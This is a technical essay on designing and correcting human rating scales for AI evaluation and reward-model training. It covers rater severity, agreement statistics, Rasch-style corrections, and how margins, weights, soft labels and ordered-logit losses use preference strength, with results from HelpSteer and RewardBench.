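Checklists work best when each criterion has a definite answer. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), two people checked AI answers to Brazilian university entrance exams against yes-or-no criteria and agreed on 94.5% of 200 judgements. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.82, compared with a little below 0.4 for the HealthBench physicians. With the exam criteria, raters check whether an answer contains a particular fact or step, while many HealthBench criteria require them to judge whether an answer handles something appropriately. To make that judgement, a rater still has to decide where the cut point is.

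Matters of taste are harder to split up. A poem can have fourteen lines, rhyme correctly, mention the sea and still be dull, and adding a criterion such as "is moving" only turns the overall rating into a binary one. Clearer criteria may also increase agreement without making the ratings more valid. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the instructions for rating summaries made AI judges agree more with each other but brought them no closer to human ratings, and that simply listing sub-criteria slightly reduced their agreement.

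In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, additive checklists improved writing even though they damaged medical answers. AI judges that saw no checklist preferred the trained model's writing almost every time. The paper leaves open why the checklists helped writing. AI judges may have different tastes from human readers, so a developer should test the results with people before relying on checklists for creative work.

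For tasks that combine requirements with taste, such as a wedding speech that must mention certain people and be funny, raters can answer the yes-or-no questions and then give an overall rating. The developer should read the outputs that meet every criterion but get a low overall rating, because they best show which criteria are missing.

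## Making different raters' grades comparable

Each rater decides what deserves a 4, so two people who perceive an answer the same way can give it different grades if their cut points differ. Suppose five raters all perceive three chatbot answers as worth −1.0, 0.6 and 1.5, on a scale where the average answer is worth 0 and the standard deviation is 1.

| Rater | Cut points | Grades for the three answers |
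|---|---|---|
| Typical | −1.24, −0.38, 0.38, 1.24 | 2, 4, 5 |
| Severe | −0.74, 0.12, 0.88, 1.74 | 1, 3, 4 |
| Prefers extremes | −0.50, −0.15, 0.15, 0.50 | 1, 5, 5 |
| Avoids extremes | −2.48, −0.76, 0.76, 2.48 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Has a wide fourth grade | −1.24, −0.38, 0.38, 2.00 | 2, 4, 4 |

The severe rater has higher cut points than the typical one. The rater who prefers extremes has cut points closer together, and the last rater spaces them unevenly. The severe rater and the one who avoids extremes both give the middle answer a 3, so a developer can tell them apart only by their other grades. Psychologists use the term "response style" for a habit of favoring certain grades regardless of the question.

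### How much raters differ

*Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage* (Kutscher, Crayen and Eid, 2017) cites research in which response styles account for up to 25% of the variability in scores. It also cites a study by Chang in which response styles accounted for a larger share of the variance on a six-point scale than on a four-point one. This fits Lee Cronbach's warning that longer scales can become more reliable without becoming more valid.

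Kutscher and colleagues analyzed how 7,036 Australian employees rated five aspects of their jobs from 0 to 10. About 40% of the employees distinguished up to six levels. Another 33% mostly used the two ends of the scale, sometimes with a narrow middle, and the remaining 27% used about four levels, mainly near the ends. Reliability was 0.67 for the raw answers but 0.59 after Kutscher and colleagues corrected for these habits. (In Kutscher and Eid's later experiment, a similar correction didn't remove the advantage of longer scales.)

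People also differ in how readily they choose the extremes on short scales. In *How Extreme Is It Anyways?*, Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1,457 sets of answers from 15-year-old students in many countries, all on four-point scales. When they compared all their models at once, in every set one that allowed for differences in extreme responding fit better than one that didn't. Each set had at least 1,000 students, enough to detect even small differences, but the differences weren't small. In the models that usually fit best, the choice between a mild answer and an extreme one depended about as much on the student's style as on the attitude being measured.

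These people were describing themselves, and raters of AI outputs may differ less or more. Differences in severity mattered little among the HealthBench physicians, perhaps because their yes-or-no criteria were specific. Professional translators differed more visibly when they marked errors in machine translations for *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024). From reading the data, Riley and colleagues suspect that translators often disagree about whether an error is minor or major.

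### What a comparison removes

Suppose a rater's impression of an output is

a + b × quality

where a is lower for a severe rater and b is larger for one who tends toward extremes. The difference between the rater's impressions of A and B is then

b × (quality of A − quality of B)

Severity has dropped out. The rater's b remains, but it can't change which output is better, so a plain choice between A and B avoids both problems.

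The b matters again once raters grade how much better one response is. If A is better by 0.8, a rater whose threshold for "much better" is 0.5 will choose that grade, while a rater whose threshold is 1.5 will choose "slightly better". This may be why the two vendors for HelpSteer3 returned such different grades. The method in *Beyond Binary Preferences* can't correct for this difference because it fits one set of cut points for all raters.

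The grades still help predict which response other raters will prefer. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a test that left out one annotator and used only HelpSteer3 pairs where the rest agreed on the better response. The stronger their grades, the more likely the left-out annotator was to prefer the same response. But neither this result nor the similar one in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* shows that the grades are evenly spaced, or that a 3 from one person means as much as a 3 from another.

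One way to handle raters' different cut points is to compare strengths only within the same rater. If a rater calls one preference clear and another slight, the first is probably stronger, wherever that rater draws the line between them. *ResponseRank* uses stated strengths this way, but its 3.0-point gain on a test of reward models came from using agreement between annotators as the measure of strength.

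Comparisons don't remove a rater's preferences about features that only one answer has. A rater who dislikes bullet points will mark down whichever answer has them. Some raters may also favor the answer on the left, but developers can balance this out by randomizing the order.

Developers who need absolute ratings can get some of the same benefit by having one person rate all the outputs for a given prompt, because a severe rater then lowers every system's score by a similar amount. Riley and colleagues strongly recommend this arrangement after simulating many repeated evaluations with nearly 140,000 ratings of translated segments. They checked how often a repeat reproduced the ranking of the translation systems.

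### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement between raters is the percentage of grades that match, but it depends heavily on the number of levels. If two raters answer at random and use every level equally often, they will match half the time with two levels and a fifth of the time with five.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. (It comes from the same Jacob Cohen who calculated the cost of splitting a scale in two.) The formula is

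kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the product of the two raters' shares for each level, summed over all levels. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose one pair of raters agrees on 70% of binary labels, another pair agrees on 52% of five-point labels, and every rater uses all the levels equally often.

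| Labels | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 70% | 50% | (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.4 |
| Five-point | 52% | 20% | (0.52 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.4 |

If perceived quality is normally distributed, 70% agreement on the binary labels implies a correlation of about 0.59 between the two raters' perceptions, while 52% exact agreement on the five-point labels implies a correlation of about 0.86 for the other pair. Percent agreement, which makes the binary labels look better, and kappa, which makes the two scales look equally good, are therefore both misleading.

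The difference shows up if the developer reduces both sets of labels to the same two levels, counting a 4 or 5 as good and anything lower as not good. The second pair would then agree about 83% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.65. Their five-point labels looked no better than the binary ones because kappa treated a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement. A developer who tests two scales should therefore merge the finer labels before comparing agreement, using the cut that best matches the coarser question. This shows whether the finer scale makes raters less consistent about the basic distinction, but not whether the extra levels are useful.

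Weighted kappa handles the problem differently by penalizing large disagreements more. The usual version squares the distance between the two grades:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

With five evenly used grades, the average squared difference expected by chance is 4. If two raters match 52% of the time and are otherwise one grade apart, their average squared difference is 0.48 and weighted kappa is 0.88. If they are otherwise two grades apart, the average is 1.92 and weighted kappa is 0.52. Plain kappa is 0.4 in both cases. Plain and weighted kappa are the same for binary labels, so reporting weighted kappa for a five-point scale next to kappa for a binary one will usually make the five-point scale look better than it should.

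All these versions of kappa can be low when nearly every output gets the same grade. If two raters each approve 90% of answers, they will agree 82% of the time by chance, so 88% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.33. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) gives an example from an OpenAI dataset in which raters graded summaries of news articles from 1 to 7. For factual accuracy, raters matched exactly 68.5% of the time, but weighted kappa was 0.50. Most raters gave many 7s, either because the summaries were accurate or because the raters couldn't tell the top grades apart.

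The intraclass correlation treats grades as numbers and divides their variance by source:

variance between outputs / (variance between outputs + variance between raters + remaining variance)

In the earlier example, where outputs accounted for 40% of the variance, raters' strictness for 40% and chance for 20%, the coefficient is 0.4. This version measures absolute agreement, so it counts differences in strictness as error. Versions that leave strictness out would give 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, for the same ratings.

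Averaging several raters' grades divides the last two terms by the number of raters. In this example, the intraclass correlation rises from 0.4 for one rater to 0.89 for the average of 12. A published figure therefore means little unless it's clear whether it describes one rater or a panel's average.

High agreement doesn't prove the levels work as intended. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine AI models answer ten questions about how hateful social media comments were. The models agreed well about whether a comment called for violence (0.758 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance). But the five levels for that question were out of order in the fitted statistical model, which suggests the AI models weren't using them as steps on a single scale.

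Human raters had trouble with these questions too. To get a scale that worked for people, Sachdeva and Boudol merged levels in seven of the nine five-level questions, making four of them binary. Degrees of agreement make sense for a question about respect, but it's less clear what a middle level would mean for a question about advocating genocide.

### Does the range of the scale matter?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students score 150 items on three ranges: 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six tests covering subjects such as toxicity, moral choices, summaries and chatbot answers. Six AI models scored the same items. The table shows intraclass correlations for the students' average and for the match between that average and the models' average.

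| Range | Human panel | Human–model agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.840 |

Li and colleagues tested the effect of a scale's range, not its resolution, because raters could use fractions on every range. A student who wanted to give 74 out of 100 could give 3.7 out of 5. The result is therefore not evidence for a coarse scale. Results also didn't get steadily worse as the range widened, since 0–100 did almost as well as 0–5 and the range between them did worst.

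The human differences are also small. The panel figures convert to single-student reliabilities of about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63. Most of the drop for 0–10 came from the six men, whose panel reliability fell from 0.904 on the 0–5 range to 0.836, while the women's stayed at 0.93. With groups this small, one or two students could have caused the drop.

The 0–5 range gave the best human–model agreement on four of the six tests. On MT-Bench, whose open-ended chatbot questions are the closest to ordinary AI feedback, 0–10 did best (0.570, against 0.517 for 0–5 and 0.470 for 0–100). A developer can reasonably choose 0–5 because it is familiar, but Li and colleagues' results are weak evidence that this range makes people more consistent.

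### Learning each rater's habits

Finer grades can become more useful if a developer knows how each person uses the scale. Kagrecha and colleagues asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics at family gatherings. Each worker answered all of them on an 11-point scale from −5 to +5. The team then tried to predict how 19 of the workers had answered, using the answers of some of the other 20.

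The simple method counted how many of the sampled workers gave each grade and adjusted the result toward the usual distribution of answers. The learned method used a small neural network trained on other questions. The network could learn, for example, that when one worker gave a −2, most other people usually answered positively.

| Scale | Raters the network needed to match the simple method |
|---|---|
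| Binary | About 17 instead of 18 |
| Five-point | About 44% fewer |
| Eleven-point | About 54% fewer |

Kagrecha and colleagues explain this with the example of a harsh rater. To estimate how many people would give a grade of at most 1, the simple method checks only whether each sampled rater's grade was above or below that point, and ignores how far below it was. But a slightly negative grade from a harsh rater may mean that most people would approve, while a very negative one may mean they wouldn't. Binary labels don't record how negative a grade is, so the network has little extra to learn from.

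The percentages compare two ways of combining labels on the same scale, so they don't mean that a developer who switches from binary to five-point labels needs 44% fewer raters. Kagrecha and colleagues also created the binary and five-point labels by merging the 11-point answers, so the experiment can't show how people behave when they are given fewer options.

The savings were smaller, at 29% with a five-point scale and 36% with an eleven-point scale, when the team measured performance in ways closer to how developers train reward models. Training the network also takes extra labels. In the team's example with 10,000 questions and a five-point scale, the total falls from 200,000 labels to 160,000, a saving of 20%. The network also needs the same people to answer many questions, which is unusual in projects with thousands of crowdworkers, so a developer with a small, stable team of raters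 is more likely to benefit.

### Describing the levels and training the raters

Developers can reduce differences between raters by describing what each grade means before collecting labels. Under OpenAI's instructions for the summaries, a summary got a 7 for coherence if it was "perfectly clear", a 4 if it had mistakes that made it a bit hard to understand, and a 1 if it was impossible to understand. A summary with any statement that wasn't in the article could get at most a 5 for accuracy.

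Raters still differed in severity, with three of the 15 consistently lenient and three mostly severe. The instructions did not describe most of the intermediate grades, so raters had to decide for themselves what separated a 5 from a 6 for coherence. This is a practical argument for fewer levels, because a developer can write five distinct descriptions more easily than eleven.

Worked examples can show raters where the boundary between grades lies when a written definition can't. Annotators for *ReasonEdit* (2026), which trains a model to evaluate edited images, first practiced on successful edits, obvious failures and borderline cases. The borderline cases are probably the most useful, because raters who draw the line in different places will often agree about the obvious ones. In *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025), the raters reviewed a pilot set together and discussed how they interpreted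 each criterion.

Some indirect evidence suggests that training helps. Companies that score school essays train and calibrate their raters carefully, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish cite research that found few large rater effects among them. But many of these raters also do the job for years, so experience could explain part of this result. A drawback of group discussion is that it can raise agreement simply by leading everyone to adopt the most confident person's view.

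### Rescaling the grades afterwards

The usual correction is to subtract a rater's average from each of their grades and divide by the standard deviation of that rater's grades. If a severe rater averages 2.5 and a lenient one averages 3.5, both with a standard deviation of 1, the first rater's 3 and the second rater's 4 both become +0.5. *Neural networks for Text-to-Speech evaluation* (2026) reports that, after this correction, ratings of computer-generated speech were more closely related to measurable features of the recordings.

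Rescaling each rater's grades to an average of zero assumes that all raters saw outputs of similar quality. If one rater graded only a strong model and another only a weak one, both models get an average of zero and the difference between them is lost. Rescaling also requires enough grades from each rater to estimate their average. With ten grades and a standard deviation of 1 point, that estimate is typically off by about 0.3 points.

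Riley and colleagues recommend this correction only weakly, because it helped most in evaluations that ignored their other advice. If each rater judges every system's output for the same inputs, a rater's severity affects all systems about equally, so there is less to correct.

Standard deviations also poorly describe grades that cluster at one end of the scale. ReasonEdit used each annotator's percentiles instead. Suppose one annotator gives a 5 to 60% of outputs and another gives it to 10%. The first annotator's 5s cover the 40th to 100th percentiles, with a midpoint of 70, while the second's cover the 90th to 100th, with a midpoint of 95. On a normal curve, these midpoints correspond to 0.52 and 1.64, so the rarer 5 counts for more. No rescaling can recover distinctions that a rater never made, so all of the first annotator's 5s get the same new score.

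Another approach is to adjust grades using raters' written explanations. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023), GPT-4 used annotators' explanations to turn their labels into finer scores. On 145 cases, these scores were closer on average to experts' reference scores than those from the other methods tested. But the experts were rescaling the same judgements, so the result mainly shows that GPT-4 can do this task much as experts do. Raters also have to write the explanations, which takes time.

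### Estimating severity and cut points together

A more complete method estimates the quality of the outputs and the habits of the raters at the same time. The many-facet Rasch model, a close relative of the threshold model, looks at each pair of neighboring grades:

log(chance of the higher grade / chance of the lower grade) = quality − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater − threshold between the grades

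Suppose the quality is 1, the difficulty is 0 and the threshold between a 3 and a 4 is 0.5. For a rater with a severity of 0, the result is 0.5, so this rater picks 4 over 3 about 62% of the time. For a rater with a severity of 1, the result is −0.5, and the rate is about 38%. The thresholds can also differ between raters, to account for people who favor or avoid the extremes. *VetScore* (2026) uses this version for ratings of how harmful claims in AI answers about animal health could be.

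Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 6,312 ratings of OpenAI's summaries. T5, which had learned from example summaries, had the highest average grade of the AI systems. After the correction, two systems trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. An unusually severe rater who also favored the middle grades had rated one of these two systems, which helps explain its low raw average.

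This new ranking needs confirmation. The researchers couldn't estimate a version of the model that included the system as a factor, so they fitted the model to each system's ratings separately. Scores from separate fits may not share the same zero point. The researchers describe the work as a proof of concept, and there is no independent measure of which ranking is right.

The method also requires raters to grade some of the same outputs. If one person rates the first hundred outputs and another rates the next hundred, lower grades from the second person could mean a stricter rater or worse outputs, and there is no way to calculate which. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per output, while Riley and colleagues recommend only one so that a fixed budget covers more outputs. A developer can combine the two approaches by having everyone rate a small shared set and one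 person rate each remaining output.

When a developer repeats outputs to check for fatigue, some of them should be these shared outputs. People's preferences for extreme or middle grades are fairly stable over time, according to research cited in *Validity of Three IRT Models*, but *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) warns that severity can drift, so a correction estimated in the first week could be wrong by the tenth. The Chatbot Arena voters who grew harsher as models improved may be an example of this drift.

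### Disagreement worth keeping

All these corrections treat differences between raters as errors, but some differences are real. A rater who gives every medical answer a low grade may be severe, or may be the only one who notices missing warnings. Kagrecha and colleagues describe two policies, one on abortion and one on traffic, that each have 60% approval. Graded answers might cluster at the extremes for abortion and near the middle for traffic. A developer who averages the grades, or rescales them until raters agree, could lose that difference.

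It helps to separate a rater's general severity from disagreement about particular outputs. If a rater grades everything about one point lower than others do, adding the point back loses little information. But the developer should keep the pattern visible when a group of raters objects only to jokes about religion. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* separates the two for judgements of racist text by grouping annotators who share a perspective and estimating a separate severity scale for each group.

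Some unusual grades don't reflect a considered view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes an annotator who rated the harmfulness of a mild description of animal abuse at 100 out of 100, but a more graphic version at 6. Having raters grade a few disputed outputs again would help identify such cases, because raters should repeat a considered grade but usually won't repeat a careless one. Developers should also store the original grades with an anonymous identifier for each rater, so they can redo any correction that turns out to have removed a real difference of opinion.

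## Using the grades in training

Most developers who collect graded comparisons reduce the grades to binary labels for training. To use the strength of a preference, a developer needs a training penalty that changes with the grade. Researchers have tried at least five such penalties, and a strong preference affects training quite differently under each.

### Five penalties

Let d be the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, and suppose the rater preferred A. The Bradley–Terry penalty is

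−log σ(d), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

Training changes the scores in proportion to the gradient, the slope of the penalty. Here each label raises d, the preferred output's score minus the rejected output's, with a gradient of size 1 − σ(d), which is the probability the model gave to the rejected output. If d is 1, the gradient's size is 0.27, whether the rater found A slightly better or much better.

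In 2023, *Llama 2* added a margin, m, that depends on the grade:

−log σ(d − m)

With a margin m, the training push to widen the gap d between the reward model's scores for the two responses is 1 − σ(d − m), which stays large until d is well above m. Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for its four grades, and a smaller set of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Lambert notes that developers with absolute ratings can use the difference between them as the margin, so ratings of 5 and 2 give a margin of 3.

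For HelpSteer2-Preference in 2024, Wang and colleagues instead multiplied the whole penalty by a weight, w, of 1, 2 or 3:

−w log σ(d)

With a weight of 3, a "much better" label pushes three times as hard as a "slightly better" one, as if the same pair appeared three times in the data. But a weight doesn't set a target for the distance between the scores. When the preferred response already scores 3 points higher (d = 3), a "much better" label pushes with a force of 0.50 under a margin of 3, but only 0.14 under a weight of 3. When the model is badly wrong, at d = −3, the weight pushes almost three times as hard as the margin.

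Soft labels turn each grade into a probability, p, that A is really better:

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

The push on the score difference d is p − σ(d), where p is the value set for the grade. The push falls to zero when σ(d) equals p and reverses at larger differences, pulling the scores back together. *Beyond Binary Preferences* gives 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example values of p for four grades. With these values, the push reverses when d exceeds about 2.9 for the strongest grade and about 0.6 for the weakest.

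The ordered logit uses the threshold model itself for training. It learns the cut points along with the scores, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the rater's grade. Suppose the cut points are −1.5, −0.3, 0.3 and 1.5, and d is 1. The chance that the perceived difference falls below a cut point is σ(cut point − d), which gives 0.08, 0.21, 0.33 and 0.62. With 0 added at the start of this list and 1 at the end, the differences between neighboring values are the probabilities of the five grades.

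| Grade | Probability | Push on d |
|---|---|---|
| B much better | 0.08 | −0.92 |
| B slightly better | 0.14 | −0.71 |
| About equal | 0.12 | −0.45 |
| A slightly better | 0.29 | −0.05 |
| A much better | 0.38 | 0.62 |

The push equals the total probability of the lower grades minus that of the higher grades. At d = 1, the model already predicts roughly "A slightly better", so that label hardly changes the scores.

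The all-threshold loss treats every cut point as a separate yes-or-no question about whether A is better by more than that amount. Its penalty is the sum of

−log σ(d − c) for each cut point c below the rater's grade, and

−log σ(c − d) for each cut point c above it

A prediction that is off by three grades is on the wrong side of three cut points, so it adds more to the loss than a prediction that is off by one.

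| Penalty, at d = 1 | Push from "slightly better" | Push from "much better" | What the developer sets by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.27 | 0.27 | Nothing |
| Margin of 1 or 3 | 0.50 | 0.88 | A margin for each grade |
| Weight of 1 or 3 | 0.27 | 0.81 | A weight for each grade |
| Soft label of 0.75 or 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.22 | A probability for each grade |
| Ordered logit | −0.05 | 0.62 | A limit on the size of the cut points |
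| All-threshold | 0.24 | 1.24 | A limit on the size of the cut points |

A higher learning rate would increase all of these pushes, so the contrast between the two grades matters more than the size of either.

### What the penalties do to the scores

The methods also differ in how far apart the scores end up. Suppose many raters label each pair, and their labels follow the threshold model with cut points at −1, 0 and 1. The table shows the final score difference each method would produce.

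| Method | True difference of 0.2 | True difference of 1 | True difference of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, ignoring the grades | 0.20 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Margins of 1 and 3 | 0.77 | 3.1 | 5.9 |
| Weights of 1 and 3 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| Soft labels of 0.75 and 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Ordered logit or all-threshold, with the right cut points | 0.20 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Margins stretch small differences the most, because even nearly equal outputs get some "much better" labels, and each of those labels requires a wide gap in scores. Meta saw something similar in Llama 2, where the margin pushed reward scores toward two clusters, especially when the margin was larger. The team warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to this kind of change. Weights stretch all differences by a similar factor, which is mostly harmless because the developer can rescale the scores.

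Bradley–Terry also gets the differences right, but only with many votes on each pair or on similar pairs, which most training sets lack.

### Keeping the cut points from growing

Learning the cut points causes a problem that the other penalties avoid. *Beyond Binary Preferences* proves that if a model has sorted every training pair into the right grade, it can always reduce the penalty further by multiplying all the scores and cut points by the same number. In the example above, changing d to 10 and the cut points on either side to 3 and 15 raises the probability of "A slightly better" from 0.29 to 0.99, although the model has learned nothing new about the outputs.

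In principle, noisy labels limit this growth, because the cost of each wrongly sorted pair grows along with the scores. But a large model that sees the same data several times can memorize most of the labels, noise included. (Bradley–Terry scores can grow in the same way.)

The remedy is regularization, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared cut points. The outer cut points kept growing throughout training without this penalty, and adding it stabilized both the cut points and the scores. In the experiments, the strength of the penalty had to be between about 0.1 and 5, and the best value depended on the model and the dataset. The method therefore still needs one hand-set number, in place of several.

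### How much human grades have helped

Most of the experiments measure how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. RewardBench, the most common test, has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer.

| Experiment | Source of the strengths | Test | Gain over ignoring strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2* (2023), small margin | Raters' grades | Meta's own comparisons | 0.5 points |
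| Wang and colleagues (2024), margin | Raters' grades | RewardBench | 0.0 points |
| Wang and colleagues (2024), weight | Raters' grades | RewardBench | 1.2 points |
| *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024), five levels | A reward model | RewardBench | 3.5 and 4.3 points |
| *ResponseRank* (2025), stated grades | Raters' grades | RewardBench 2 | 0.6 points |
| *ResponseRank* (2025), agreement | Four raters per pair | RewardBench 2 | 3.0 points |

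Grades that people gave have added about a point at most. The larger gains come from simulated grades and from agreement between several raters.

In Llama 2, accuracy on "significantly better" pairs rose from 79.1% without a margin to 80.7% with the large margin, while accuracy on "negligibly better/unsure" pairs slipped from 54.5% to 54.3%. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 in 2024 and, according to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, treated the top two grades as the same and discarded the others. Besides the growing amount of data, a shift in the grades may also have contributed to dropping the margin. As Llama 2 improved, its raters chose the weakest grade far more often and the strongest less often. Because the weakest grade had a margin of zero, the margin affected fewer and fewer pairs.

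Two papers derived margins without asking raters for them. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) estimated the strength of each preference and found that a margin alone brought only minor improvements on strong preferences, because those pairs were already easy to separate. Combining the margin with soft labels worked better. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) set the margin from the reward model's own confidence and also reported gains. But a model's estimate of preference strength can't reflect anything that only the rater noticed.

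### The HelpSteer2 experiments

Wang and colleagues compared Bradley–Terry training, margins and weights on the same 6,766 pairs, using a 70-billion-parameter model. The weighted version scored 92.7% on RewardBench, and the other two each scored 91.5%. Most of the gain was on difficult chat questions and safety, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 97.9% to 96.0%.

They think the margin did worse partly because it penalizes predictions that are already correct. For a "much better" pair at d = 1, the penalty is 2.1 with a margin and 0.9 with a weight. But training depends on the slope of the penalty, not its size, and the slopes there are nearly equal (0.88 and 0.81). The more plausible explanation is that the margin keeps pushing apart scores that are already far apart, while the weight concentrates training on serious mistakes.

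Part of the 1.2-point gain may also be luck. For each version, the team tried three learning rates and several saved models, then reported the one with the best RewardBench score. Each figure may therefore be the best of up to 12 attempts on the test itself, and the team gives no margins of error.

Absolute ratings did just as well as comparisons. A model trained with a squared-error loss to predict the helpfulness rating of a single answer scored 93.0%. Training that model further on the comparisons gave 92.7% without the strengths, 93.0% with the strengths as margins and 93.7% with them as weights. Ratings and comparisons seem to contain somewhat different information, because the further training didn't help when the team derived the comparisons from the ratings (92.9%).

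Cleaning the data mattered about as much as using the preference strengths. The team averaged the three closest labels for each pair and dropped pairs on which even those three were far apart. Keeping these pairs lowered the best version's score from 93.7% to 92.7%, and using all the labels instead of the closest three lowered it to 92.3%. Before cleaning, the raters' weighted kappa was only 0.49. A developer who has only one grade per pair can't clean the data this way, so the grades may help less.

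The strengths made no measurable difference when the team trained chatbots on them directly with DPO.

| DPO version | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths ignored | 8.66 | 40.4% | 52.8% |
| Margin | 8.58 | 41.1% | 52.6% |
| Weight | 8.74 | 41.0% | 52.9% |

The team concludes that the weighted version is best and that this shows the importance of modeling strength. But the AlpacaEval scores have a standard error of about 1.7 points and the Arena Hard scores are uncertain by almost 3 points either way, so the results don't show a clear difference between the versions. On Arena Hard, all three scored below the model they started from (55.7%). A chatbot trained with the best reward model and a different reinforcement learning method reached 85.0%, but the team didn't repeat that training with a reward model that ignored the strengths. NVIDIA still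 kept the weighting for HelpSteer3 in 2025.

### Learned cut points compared with hand-set numbers

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of the five penalties. The team trained three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested each on RewardBench and a similar test, RM-Bench, for a total of 12 comparisons. The ordered logit with symmetric cut points, in which "much better" for A and for B begin at the same distance from zero, scored highest in seven. On average across all 12, it scored 2.0 points above margins, 1.8 above weights and 4.3 above soft labels. The all-threshold loss was about a point below margins.

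The results behind these averages vary a lot. The ordered logit was 4.1 points ahead of the best hand-set alternative in one comparison and 3.9 points behind in another. The team trained each model only once, with a single random seed. Allowing the cut points for A and B to differ, which adds only three parameters to a model with billions, lowered the average by 3.5 points. Such a small change shouldn't matter that much, so I suspect much of the variation comes from unstable training.

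The main comparison also lacks a model that ignored the grades. A separate analysis included one, which made 433 errors on RewardBench, compared with 282 for the ordered logit. When it was wrong, it favored the worse answer by 3.8 points on average, compared with 0.5 for the ordered logit. The lower error count is encouraging, although it comes from one pair of models. The smaller errors are hard to interpret because regularization shrinks all the scores, including the correct ones. A fair comparison would divide each error by the typical spread of that model's scores.

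The ordered logit can also predict the grade itself. On HelpSteer3 validation data, its prediction was exactly right for about 55% of pairs and within one level for about 85%. On the HelpSteer2 test set, the figures were 29.7% and 72.5%. Ties make up about 22% of that dataset and slight preferences 33%, so always guessing "tie" would be within one level about 55% of the time. The ordered logit has therefore learned something about preference strength, but less than one might assume from the 72.5% alone.

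The team also fitted cut points to models already trained with margins, weights or soft labels. Their predictions were within one level of the labeled level for only 37–49% of the test pairs, which is worse than always guessing "tie". The models had probably fitted their training data so closely that the cut points didn't carry over to new pairs.

In another experiment, the team moved training labels up or down by one level at random. Even when they moved every label, the RewardBench score barely changed (84.6% compared with 84.3%). They present this as evidence that the method is robust to raters' mistakes. It also suggests that the exact grades contributed little to the score, because a shift of one level can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. Replacing half the labels with completely random ones lowered the score much more, to 75.7%.

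### Why finer labels should help, in theory

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical argument for finer labels. It represents each label as a number between 0 and 1. Suppose 80% of people would prefer response A to response B. The paper assumes that the labels for this pair average 0.8 on any scale. A binary scale has only 0 and 1, so 80% of the labels must be 1. A three-level scale can reach the same average with 60% of labels at 1 and 40% at 0.5, which stands for a tie.

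With the soft-label penalty, both scales lead to the same reward model if the data are unlimited, because the expected penalty depends only on the average label. With limited data, the variance of the labels also matters. It is 0.16 on the binary scale and 0.06 on the three-level scale, and it can be zero on a scale with a level at exactly 0.8.

The theorem applies when each finer label equals the average of the coarser labels it could stand for. Every scale that meets the assumption relates to binary labels this way. The model's Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily it can fit pure noise, is then never higher with the finer labels than with the coarser ones. This can lower the theoretical limit on how much worse the model does on new data than on its training data, but it doesn't guarantee a better model.

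Real raters may not satisfy the assumption, because giving the right label requires knowing roughly how many other people would agree. The team suggests telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response. This would at least give the grades a common meaning, but people may be poor at guessing what others prefer.

To test the theory, the team used a large reward model to calculate the probability that each answer was better, then turned these probabilities into labels with two, three or five levels. They trained two small models five times on each kind of label.

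| Labels | Llama, similar data | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, similar data | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

On data similar to the training set, the differences are within the variation between runs. On RewardBench, most of the gain comes from adding a middle level, and going from three levels to five adds little or nothing. The gain also depends on the penalty. With an alternative called the hinge loss, which drops to zero once the scores are far enough apart, five levels beat two by only 0.8 points.

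The simulation makes the finer labels look better than they would be in practice. Each simulated rater chose one of the two levels closest to the true probability. If 80% of people prefer A, a binary label favors B one time in five, but a three-level or five-level label never does. Real raters sometimes prefer the worse answer even when they use a finer scale. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of removing most of the label noise, which adding more options doesn't do by itself.

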